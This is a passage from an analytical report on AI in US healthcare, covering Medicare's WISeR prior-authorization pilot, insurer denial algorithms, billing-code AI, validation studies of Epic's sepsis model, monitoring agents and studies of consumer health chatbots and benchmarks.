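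Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials say the reviews can reduce fraud and contain costs, while some doctors and patients call the pilot "horrendous". Much of the criticism concerns how the companies earn money. They receive a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, so they can earn more by refusing more requests.

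As safeguards, CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal and doesn't pay for refusals that are overturned on resubmission or appeal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense, and the company gets at most one payment per patient, according to a CMS information sheet posted by Warren County, New Jersey. Since June, doctors with an approval rate of at least 80% have received a one-year exemption, according to *WISeR Model*, a page by Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state. However, low quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to documents published in September by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot.

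The delays are well documented, partly because CMS itself complained about them. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets a 72-hour deadline for requests sent through a company's website. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS had also learned that the Arizona contractor hadn't sent any decision letters. It criticized Virtix Health for blank or incomplete letters and questioned its pattern of denials. In records EFF obtained, one request went unanswered for 83 days, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved.

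Harm to patients is less well established. EFF says the documents show it, and they include complaints from doctors' offices about patients crying in pain while they waited. These accounts are plausible, but the offices making them also have to do the extra paperwork. As Hanson points out, CMS's letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a senator released them, but they are the most detailed public evidence on patients.

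Whether the companies refuse too many requests is also in dispute. EFF alleges that they do, while CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, as Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* explains. EFF is suing for records, not for a ruling on individual refusals, so its lawsuit won't settle this. In a June letter (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026), lawmakers complained that CMS still hadn't released comprehensive data.

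The best numbers on the role of AI come from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the contractor there, Cohere Health, approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after its physicians' review. So physicians approved about 58% of the requests that hadn't passed at first. The software could often be wrong and people correct it, or it could approve only the clearest cases and send the rest to a physician, in which case those 58% aren't errors.

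According to AASM, a sleep medicine association, EFF compares the Texas figures in its complaint with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The comparison is weak, since CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste.

Many of the WISeR pilot's failures don't seem to involve AI judgment. The Arizona contractor blamed technical problems that it said didn't affect clinical review. The Ohio contractor's software was so far from finished that the contractor planned to approve every request automatically at first. The pilot therefore shows how a badly run approval system can harm patients, but it provides little evidence about how accurately AI reviews requests.

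### Private insurers

Private insurers have used automated reviews for longer. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software was simple by current standards, but the case shows that a rule requiring only a doctor's sign-off can offer little protection.

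The best-known lawsuit over algorithmic coverage denials is weak evidence about error rates. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care and that patients won more than 90% of appeals against such denials. UnitedHealth said the tool didn't make coverage decisions. Even if the 90% figure is correct, it isn't the algorithm's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

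Wrongful denials can also happen without AI. The letter from DelBene's office cites a 2022 report by federal inspectors who found that Medicare Advantage plans had denied services that met Medicare's own rules. To measure AI's effect on wrongful denials, researchers would need to have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, some made with the software and some without it.

### Billing codes

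After a visit or hospital stay, coders translate the record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which largely determine the payment. About half of US hospitals use AI somewhere in billing, but the best model on the MedCode benchmark scored about 64%. The hospital loses money if a wrong code pays too little, while a code that pays too much makes the insurer or the patient overpay and may add an illness the patient doesn't have to their record.

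A common concern is that AI raises billing intensity, the amount a hospital charges for patients who are equally sick. If a clinic's average bill rises by 5% after it starts using an ambient scribe, the increase could have different explanations. The old bills may have been too low because doctors were too busy to write down all the work they did. Or the scribe may record a passing remark about low mood in a way that supports a code for depression.

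A randomized trial could show that the scribe caused the rise, but not which explanation is right. To determine that, independent coders would have to compare the bills with recordings of the visits and count errors that raise the bill separately from errors that lower it. A model whose errors all raise the bill can have the same accuracy score as one whose errors cancel out, although only the first systematically overcharges people.

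### Whether people can correct the errors

Many errors made by administrative tools are easy to reverse. If a form has a mistyped member number, the website may reject it at once, and correcting it takes a minute. Many people consider these tools low-risk because staff can fix forms, doctors can resubmit requests and patients can appeal. Xu and colleagues used similar reasoning when they put administrative agents in the lowest of their four risk tiers. US law excludes most administrative software from the rules for medical devices.

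But people often don't contest a denial. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* describes one former executive's analysis of the limited data on insurers, which found that only 7% of denied claims led to an appeal and two-thirds of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed fewer than 5% of all denials. A smaller share of the other 93% were probably wrongful, since people tend to appeal when they have a good case. But if even one in ten of those was wrongful, the number of wrongful denials left standing would be about twice the number reversed on appeal.

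AI could help by making appeals easier to write. But in HealthAdminBench, the best agent did worse on denied claims, some of which require an appeal, than on prior authorization requests.

Checking an agent's work also takes time. Suppose a request takes staff time t to do by hand and time c to check, the agent gets a share s of requests right, and staff redo the rest from scratch. The agent saves time only if

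c + (1 − s)t < t, so c < st

For the agent to save time at the 36.3% success rate from April, checking a request would have to take less than about 36% of the time it takes to do one. At 51.9%, the limit would be about 52%. Checking may be that quick for a form with a few fields, but someone has to read the chart again to confirm that the agent hasn't missed an exception. A hospital that wants to save time will be tempted to skip this second reading, which is the part of the check that requires clinical judgment.

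A successful correction also can't undo the weeks a patient spent waiting. A hospital testing an agent would therefore measure safety better by the number of days from the doctor's order to the treatment than by the share of requests that insurers eventually approve. It should track cases from the doctors' orders rather than the insurers' replies, because the replies would leave out any request the agent never sent.

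## Monitoring: risk alerts and home data

A monitoring tool has to work before anyone suspects a problem, unlike a diagnostic program, which a doctor opens when they already think something may be wrong with the patient. It runs constantly, mostly on people who are fine, and someone has to choose how high a risk must be before the tool interrupts a nurse. A correct alert helps the patient only if someone responds in time.

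Sepsis is the main reason hospitals want risk alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths. Most American hospitals use AI to predict inpatients' risks, and Dutta and colleagues call Epic's sepsis model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in healthcare. The current version scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Independent teams have tested the model repeatedly, so its history is a good guide to what can go wrong with monitoring.

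### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or go on to develop it. Alert burden is the work that alerts create for staff, often measured as the number of alerts per real case.

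Suppose 1,000 patients enter a hospital and 20 of them will develop sepsis. The hospital's alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which sounds good:

| | Will develop sepsis | Won't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct, so the PPV is 14%. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of patients who develop sepsis, then

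PPV = sp ÷ [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

In a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, the same alert would have a PPV of 67%. In the whole hospital, where 2% do, its specificity would have to be about 98.4% for half of the alerts to be correct.

In this example, each patient has one chance of a false alert, but a model that runs every 15 minutes has 96 chances a day to set one off. If each score had a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alert, and the scores were independent, 9% of healthy patients would have at least one on any given day and 38% would over five days. Scores 15 minutes apart are usually similar, so the real figures would be lower. But a tester who checks only one score per patient, as if testing a one-time diagnosis, could still badly underestimate the number of false alerts.

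With a higher alert threshold, the tool raises fewer false alerts but misses more patients. The right threshold depends on how many unnecessary checks a hospital will accept to catch one more case, which can't be determined from an accuracy score.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

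In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors' own suspicions.

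Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition that isn't meaningful to hospitals or patients.

The study also measured how often the model could have helped. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged 183 who hadn't received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients (6,971 ÷ 183) to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up. This number is much more useful than the AUC to a hospital deciding whether to switch the model on.

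### What the new version fixed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the old version, and 95 used the new one.

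To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

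MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts is correct than at Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. The thresholds also don't transfer between sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than the intended 40% of cases, and if Emory used Michigan's 14, its staff would get many more false alerts.

At Michigan, the PPV is almost the same as in the 2021 study (13% compared with 12%), but the new model catches 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for the old one. The studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement looks substantial. Nurses might not notice it, since about seven in eight alerts are still false.

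The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Some of them were probably so obviously ill on arrival that nobody needed a prediction, but a hospital that reads "60%" may not realize that the figure excludes them.

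The burden also depends on what counts as a correct alert. If an alert is correct only when sepsis begins within 12 hours, staff must handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case. If sepsis can begin at any time during the stay, the number is four to eight. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts on the same patient for a set period, such as eight hours. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduces the total, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate, and a patient who gets worse during those eight hours won't set off a new one.

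### Different hospitals, different definitions

Epic's own figures for the first version of its sepsis model were a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, described in IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very sick.

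The second version has a similar pattern. In Wong and colleagues' study, it performed worst at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites that contributed only a large academic center. Results from a community hospital may not apply to a hospital with many complex patients.

Results also vary with the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham for five and a half months, covering 198,494 encounters, and scored it against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for Medicare's quality reports, 0.89 under the one most researchers use, and 0.85 under the one used for national surveillance. However, at thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alerts, the PPV was 6.8% under Medicare's definition and 11.4% under the researchers' definition. Fewer patients meet Medicare's definition, so more of the alerts count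 as false.

Easy cases also raise the overall score. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and hardly any had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a ward nurse would get the alert, the AUC under the researchers' definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

The two studies also differ on how much the model adds to what clinicians already suspect. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test. Doctors often order the lactate test, a blood test, when they suspect sepsis. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But the median warning before those orders ranged from 7.1 hours at Michigan to 1.4 hours at Emory, which may be too short to change much on a busy ward. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before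 the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

### Changes over time

A model's accuracy can drift after a hospital has tested it, for example when the laboratory changes a test or a new cancer unit brings in sicker patients. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's accuracy for each week and found no drift. This is mildly reassuring, but the period was short, and clinicians couldn't see the scores, so the researchers couldn't detect any drift that the alerts might cause.

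Accuracy becomes harder to measure once clinicians respond to alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who doesn't have sepsis. Researchers use those orders to help identify sepsis in the records, so if the patient also has signs of organ trouble, the false alert may count as correct. Conversely, if an early alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert would count as false even though it helped.

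Wong and colleagues think the first kind of error may have inflated their results. They doubt it did so by much, because sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and all four health systems already used alerts from the old one. Running both versions silently would have been the cleanest check, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

The study also wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died. That requires comparing patients with and without the alert. A randomized trial that Wong and colleagues cite made this kind of comparison to test whether sending a sepsis alert to pharmacists as well as doctors would get antibiotics to emergency patients sooner. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the alert and the staff who respond to it, so a hospital that buys the same software but has no pharmacist on call at night can't count on the same benefit.

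### Agents that start only when prompted

Many of the public healthcare skills on ClawHub are for monitoring, but research on agents has mostly skipped what monitoring requires. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies from October 2023 to June 2025 in which an LLM controlled the agent. They labeled 29 features of each system as fully implemented, partially implemented or absent. Two of these features matter most for monitoring:

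| Feature | Full | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting work when something happens, such as a new lab result | 3 | 1 | 45 (92%) |
| Detecting and correcting drift | 0 | 1 | 48 (98%) |

Vatsal and colleagues gave an agent a full label on the first feature only if it continuously watched an outside data source and acted without a user's request. An agent that checked at scheduled times got a partial label. For a full label on drift, they required statistical checks on incoming data and a way to correct the problem, such as retraining. They labeled a feature absent if a paper claimed it without describing a concrete procedure or test.

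The labels involve some judgment. At least two reviewers screened each paper for inclusion, but the team doesn't report how often reviewers agreed on the labels. Under their rules, a feature that works only in simulation should get a partial label, but Agent Hospital, which simulates an entire hospital, got a full one for responding to events. Correcting a few such labels would barely change the percentages.

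A bigger caveat is that many of the agents had no reason to monitor anybody. Nine of the 49 worked on drug discovery or clinical trials, and an agent that looks for new molecules doesn't need to respond to a drop in a patient's blood pressure. The 11 agents with a full label for "patient interaction and monitoring" are more informative. Only one of them, Agent Hospital, could start work in response to an event. The category is broad enough that an agent could qualify by booking appointments or holding a realistic conversation, so very few of the 11 may monitor patients.

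A hospital could add some of the missing parts itself, for example by having its EHR start the agent whenever a lab result arrives, but the original study never tested that combination. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) describes systems developed since June 2025, including HealthClaw, which keeps a private long-term memory of each user, and HiMe, which processes data in real time. These features make monitoring possible, but they don't show that an agent will alert the right person at the right moment.

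### Google's personal health agent

Home data are harder to interpret than hospital data. People forget to wear their watches, and no nurse is there to check a strange reading. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent Google built to work with home data and medical records. One part analyzes the numbers, a second interprets them using medical knowledge, and a third coaches the user towards a goal. A coordinating program selects which parts handle each question. If someone asks how to sleep better, the agent might calculate their average deep sleep, compare it with a recommended range and ask about their bedtime.

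Google Research's *The anatomy of a personal health agent* describes tests of an agent on ten tasks, using more than 7,000 ratings and about 1,100 hours of work by experts and ordinary users. In one task, five physicians rated the agent's interpretation of wearable data, lab results and surveys for 30 test profiles, and compared it with that of a base model from the Gemini 2.0 family. The paper reports that the physicians found the agent's summaries significantly more relevant and useful.

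*Nature* published a study of the agent in October 2026. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that the agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. A gap could be a missing caution or an overlooked sign of heart disease, so the 17% isn't a rate of harm. But people would use an agent like this repeatedly. If someone got one summary a week, and each had an independent 17% chance of a gap, the chance of at least one gap in four weeks would be 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%. Every summary would therefore still need a safety check, even if the agent is better than the model it is built on.

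The ten tasks also show that tests of diagnosis and medical knowledge are used to evaluate tools with other functions. One task consists of 2,145 multiple-choice questions and another of 1,511 sets of symptoms to diagnose. None tests whether the agent would notice a dangerous change and warn a user who hadn't asked. This may be partly because the team decided what to build by starting from surveys of users and 1,370 questions that people had typed into Google Search, Gemini and Fitbit services. Typed questions show what people want to know, but they leave out problems people haven't noticed.

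Heydari and colleagues describe the agent as research that isn't tied to any product. However, Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes a consumer tool with a similar structure, in which one agent handles the conversation and others analyze data or supply expertise. The 17% figure and the favorable ratings may not apply to that coach, which could use a newer model and different safeguards.

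### Agents that check on patients at home

Voice agents can also monitor people at home by calling them. After a patient with heart failure leaves the hospital, an agent might phone every morning to ask about weight, breathlessness and medicines, and pass worrying answers to a nurse. Polaris, one of the 49 systems that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed, is designed for conversations with patients and comes from Hippocratic AI, a company that sells such agents. It was the only system they labeled as even partially able to detect drift. They gave it full labels for safety guardrails and for letting a human step in during a task, but labeled it as unable to start work in response to outside events.

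Those labels describe the system's design, so they can't show whether its calls prevent harm. Researchers would have to study the system in live clinical work to find out, and few agents have reached that stage.

A trial of check-in calls can produce very different results depending on which patients it counts. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 patients home and 50 of them get worse. Thirty of the 50 answer the phone, and the agent alerts a nurse to 27 of those 30. Its sensitivity is 90% on completed calls but only 54% among all the patients who got worse. People who are confused or struggling to breathe may be less likely to pick up, so a company that analyzes only completed calls could report an excellent result while missing many of the sickest patients.

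The agent could treat every unanswered call as an alert, but this would again produce many false alerts. If 300 of the 950 stable patients also didn't answer, a nurse would need to follow up 320 patients to find the 20 who were getting worse, a PPV of about 6%. Nurses who make these calls have the same difficulty, so a fair trial would randomly assign patients to calls from the agent or from nurses and follow everyone, whether or not they answered. An independent team with access to hospital and death records could do this, since the agent's call logs don't record what happened to patients who never answered.

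## Patient education and health advice

Patient education tools are supposed to leave decisions to patients and their doctors. Unlike a printed leaflet, whose text is fixed, a chatbot can't keep to that role because the patient chooses what to ask next.

### From an explanation to a decision

A patient's conversation with a chatbot can move beyond education within a few minutes, with nothing on the screen to mark the change. Suppose a woman sees on her clinic's website that her blood potassium is 6.1, with a warning flag beside it. She asks a chatbot what potassium does, which is a request for education. She then enters her result and asks whether it is bad, which requires the chatbot to interpret a test. Next she asks whether to skip tonight's dose of her blood pressure tablets, which is a treatment decision. Finally, she asks whether this can wait until Monday, which is triage, or deciding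 how urgently someone needs care.

A doctor reading the same answers would know that some blood pressure drugs raise potassium, that kidney disease makes this more dangerous, and that a damaged blood sample can give a falsely high result. The doctor would probably notice if the chatbot never asked about these things, but the patient probably wouldn't, since she turned to the chatbot because she didn't know what the number meant. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point that clinicians can filter out implausible answers, while consumers can't easily tell a confident wrong answer from a sound one.

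Many people who get health information from chatbots don't check it elsewhere. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked what they read and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The sample is small, and habits may have changed since.

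An answer can also lead to treatment when the user asks only for information. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, began hallucinating and spent three weeks in hospital. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, though he criticizes their omissions.

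OpenAI describes ChatGPT's purpose as education. A spokesperson said ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would help people "understand legal and health information" (Fortune, 2026). That statement has little effect on what people type into ChatGPT.

### What people ask Copilot and ChatGPT

The most detailed public evidence on this comes from *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026). The team, all at Microsoft, randomly sampled more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with the company's chatbot in January 2026, excluding business and school accounts. Software removed names and other identifying details, and an LLM summarized each conversation and sorted it by what the user wanted. No researcher read the original conversations. Clinical scientists labeled a separate sample that was open to human review,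 and their labels agreed with the LLM's, although the paper doesn't include the agreement rate.

General health information made up just over 40% of the conversations. Nearly one in five were about the user's own symptoms or conditions, or those of someone close to them. These personal questions were more common in the evening and at night. One in seven of them was on behalf of another person, such as a child or an aging parent. Someone asking for a parent may not know which medicines the parent takes, so the chatbot may have even less information.

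The 40% probably overstates how much of this use is purely educational. A question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, could come from a student or from someone who has felt sick since starting it. The LLM labeled such ambiguous questions as general information. The largest group under that label (18.8%) was about how specific treatments, drugs or procedures work. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore treat their figure for personal questions as a minimum.

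The study has no information on what people did next, so it can't show how often the answers helped or harmed anyone. It also covers only one month, January, when New Year's resolutions may have raised the share of questions about diet and fitness.

OpenAI has published broader figures about its own product, with less detail on how it produced them. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare and that more than 40 million people send one every day. Americans send 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including how to deal with claims and bills. The report also argues for looser regulation, so OpenAI has a reason to present this use favorably.

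OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the US take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 am to 5 pm. But a clinic that keeps those hours from Monday to Friday is closed for 73% of the week. If people asked questions evenly between 7 am and 11 pm every day, about 60% of their questions would still fall outside clinic hours. So the figure shows that many people ask when they can't call their doctor, but it is only weak evidence that they ask for that reason.

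OpenAI's survey also found that three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the past three months. Rajkomar and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research group, that put the share using AI for health information or advice at about a third. Even the lower figure is a very large number of people, and companies are encouraging them to share more health data. OpenAI has added a dedicated place in ChatGPT for users' medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records*, 2026). Microsoft's Copilot Health combines records with data from wearables (Fierce Healthcare, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers*).

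### What 18,707 test questions contain

Rajkomar and colleagues examined whether public benchmarks contain the kinds of questions consumers ask. They are all employees of Apple, which sells health-tracking devices. They collected 20,034 questions from six benchmarks and removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals, leaving 18,707. Two of the benchmarks consist of short questions typical of web searches, and one consists of posts to an online forum where doctors reply. The fourth is HealthBench, and the last two use invented cases with data from Fitbit wearables.

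The team described each question with a 16-field profile:

| Part of the profile | Fields |
|---|---|
| Context | Age group; single question or conversation; length; objective data, such as lab results; amount of background; lay or technical wording; need for clarification; care setting; consumer or professional; language; region |
| Topic | Body system or condition; diseases that health agencies consider a priority; medical specialty |
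| Intent | Main goal; more specific goal; urgency and severity |

The table has 17 entries because it lists the main goal and the more specific goal separately. GPT-5.2 filled in the profiles, except for the Fitbit cases, which followed fixed rules.

Claude Opus 4.5 also labeled HealthBench, as a check on GPT-5.2's labels. The two models agreed 90.0% of the time on average, or 0.77 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two physicians then reviewed the labels on 80 questions, half of them chosen because the models had disagreed, and found about 97% of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable.

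These checks are reassuring about the main results, but they cover less than they seem to. The physicians rated only three fields (main goal, topic and risk), so they didn't check whether GPT-5.2 had correctly spotted lab results or mentions of suicide. They also judged existing labels instead of filling in the fields themselves, which makes agreement more likely. The paper's main text reports no significant differences between the two models' overall distributions, but its supplement lists five fields with such differences, including care setting and specialty.

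The benchmarks differ greatly in what people want from the answer:

| Main goal | Search questions | Forum posts | HealthBench | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about a health topic | 75.6% | 3.0% | 7.7% | 29.3% |
| Checking symptoms | 7.2% | 52.3% | 37.5% | 24.2% |
| Wellness and lifestyle | 4.3% | 1.4% | 7.3% | 20.8% |
| Medicines | 5.1% | 12.0% | 19.7% | 9.0% |
| Managing a condition | 2.7% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
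| Interpreting or choosing tests | 1.3% | 13.8% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Prevention and screening | 1.9% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 2.7% |

Health education is the largest category overall, at 29.3%, but 92% of its questions come from the two sets of search questions, which have a median length of seven or eight words and no follow-up. The benchmarks therefore mostly test education where it is least likely to turn into triage.

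The questions have gaps in the patients, documents and emergencies they cover. Lab results appear in 5.2% of questions, imaging reports in 3.8%, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%. Children feature in 6.4% and people over 65 in 4.6%. Tuberculosis and malaria, which together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, come up 64 times in total.

The figure for older people comes partly from the Fitbit data. The team expanded 857 invented cases into 3,271 questions, and these account for 659 of the 861 questions about people over 65. Without them, the share falls to 1.3%. However, most questions don't mention an age, and the team counted those as questions about adults of unspecified age. An 80-year-old's question about how a drug works would be in that group, so the benchmarks may include more questions that matter to older people than the figure suggests, though they still rarely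 test whether a model adjusts its answer for someone's age.

Suicidal thoughts come up in 73 questions and self-harm in 36, together less than 0.7% of the total. Most are long forum posts, and only four of the 73 about suicidal thoughts are part of a back-and-forth conversation. Even if a chatbot handled all four perfectly, its true failure rate in such conversations could be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence, if the four were a random sample). A single bad answer could lead to a death, so this gap matters even if such conversations are rare.

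### Whether office visits are the right comparison

Rajkomar and colleagues compare benchmark questions with visits to doctors' offices in the US. Managing chronic disease accounts for 5.5% of the questions but 39% of visits, and prevention for 2.7% of the questions but 23% of visits. They conclude that benchmarks leave out much of primary care.

Part of this difference comes from how questions and visits are categorized. A question about an insulin dose from someone with diabetes may be counted under medicines, while the survey of visits would count an appointment about the same dose as chronic care. But even if every question about medicines concerned a chronic disease, chronic care's share of the benchmarks would be only 14.5%.

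The bigger problem is that people see doctors and ask chatbots for different reasons. A patient with high blood pressure has to see a doctor because a chatbot can't renew a prescription or take a blood sample. Someone with a mild rash may ask a chatbot and never see a doctor. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is only approximate.

Logs of what people ask chatbots are a better basis for comparison, and the benchmarks look less unbalanced against them. In the Copilot study, nearly 20% of conversations were about personal symptoms or conditions, a group that also included medicines and test results. The four matching categories make up 43.5% of the benchmark questions. The comparison is rough because the Copilot study classified ambiguous questions as general information, but it does not suggest that benchmarks neglect personal health problems.

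Even the gap in test results looks smaller. Explaining lab or imaging results made up 12.8% of Copilot's conversations about symptoms, or at most about 2.6% of all conversations. Requests to interpret a test make up 3.5% of the benchmark questions. But nearly all of those requests are forum posts, and HealthBench, which tests chatbot-style replies, has only 52 of them. The Copilot data also predate the new features for sharing records, which will probably lead more people to ask about their results.

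Neither measure is enough to support a safety claim. A benchmark that matched Copilot's logs exactly would contain many easy questions about vitamins and very few about chest pain. Testers should include a higher proportion of rare, dangerous questions than users ask, and report those results separately so that a good overall score doesn't hide failures on them.

### A profile for each benchmark

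Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a published query profile summarizing its clinical topics, users' goals, the background in each question, clinical complexity, and data such as lab results. They base the idea on CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials. CONSORT requires researchers to report whom they included so that readers can judge where the results apply, but researchers don't have to prove that a drug works worse in the patients they left out. The team has released free software that generates the profile automatically.

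A clinic that wants a chatbot to explain lab results could learn from HealthBench's profile that only 82 of the benchmark's 3,692 consumer questions contain lab results. The clinic would then know to run its own test. The profile would complement the BenchmarkCard, which describes a benchmark's assumptions about users and outcomes but doesn't count its questions by topic.

The main objection, raised in an open review on PREreview, is that the study never tested whether models do worse on the missing kinds of question. The reviewer asks for a direct comparison, for example between standard questions and ones about adjusting medicines for a chronic disease. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that researchers must first find out where evidence is missing. That is reasonable, but without such a comparison their results can't show that chatbots are unsafe for older people or those with chronic diseases.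 The reviewer also points out that a finer set of categories might change the percentages and that the 0.6% for medical records uses a narrow definition. It counts text copied from a record but not patients' own summaries, which are common in consumers' questions.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, *Nature Medicine* published the first independent safety test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and others at the Icahn School of Medicine. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the design. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians used medical societies' guidelines to decide how urgent each one was. The researchers then ran every scenario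 in 16 versions, which produced 960 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care such as having no insurance, and whether someone else played down the symptoms.

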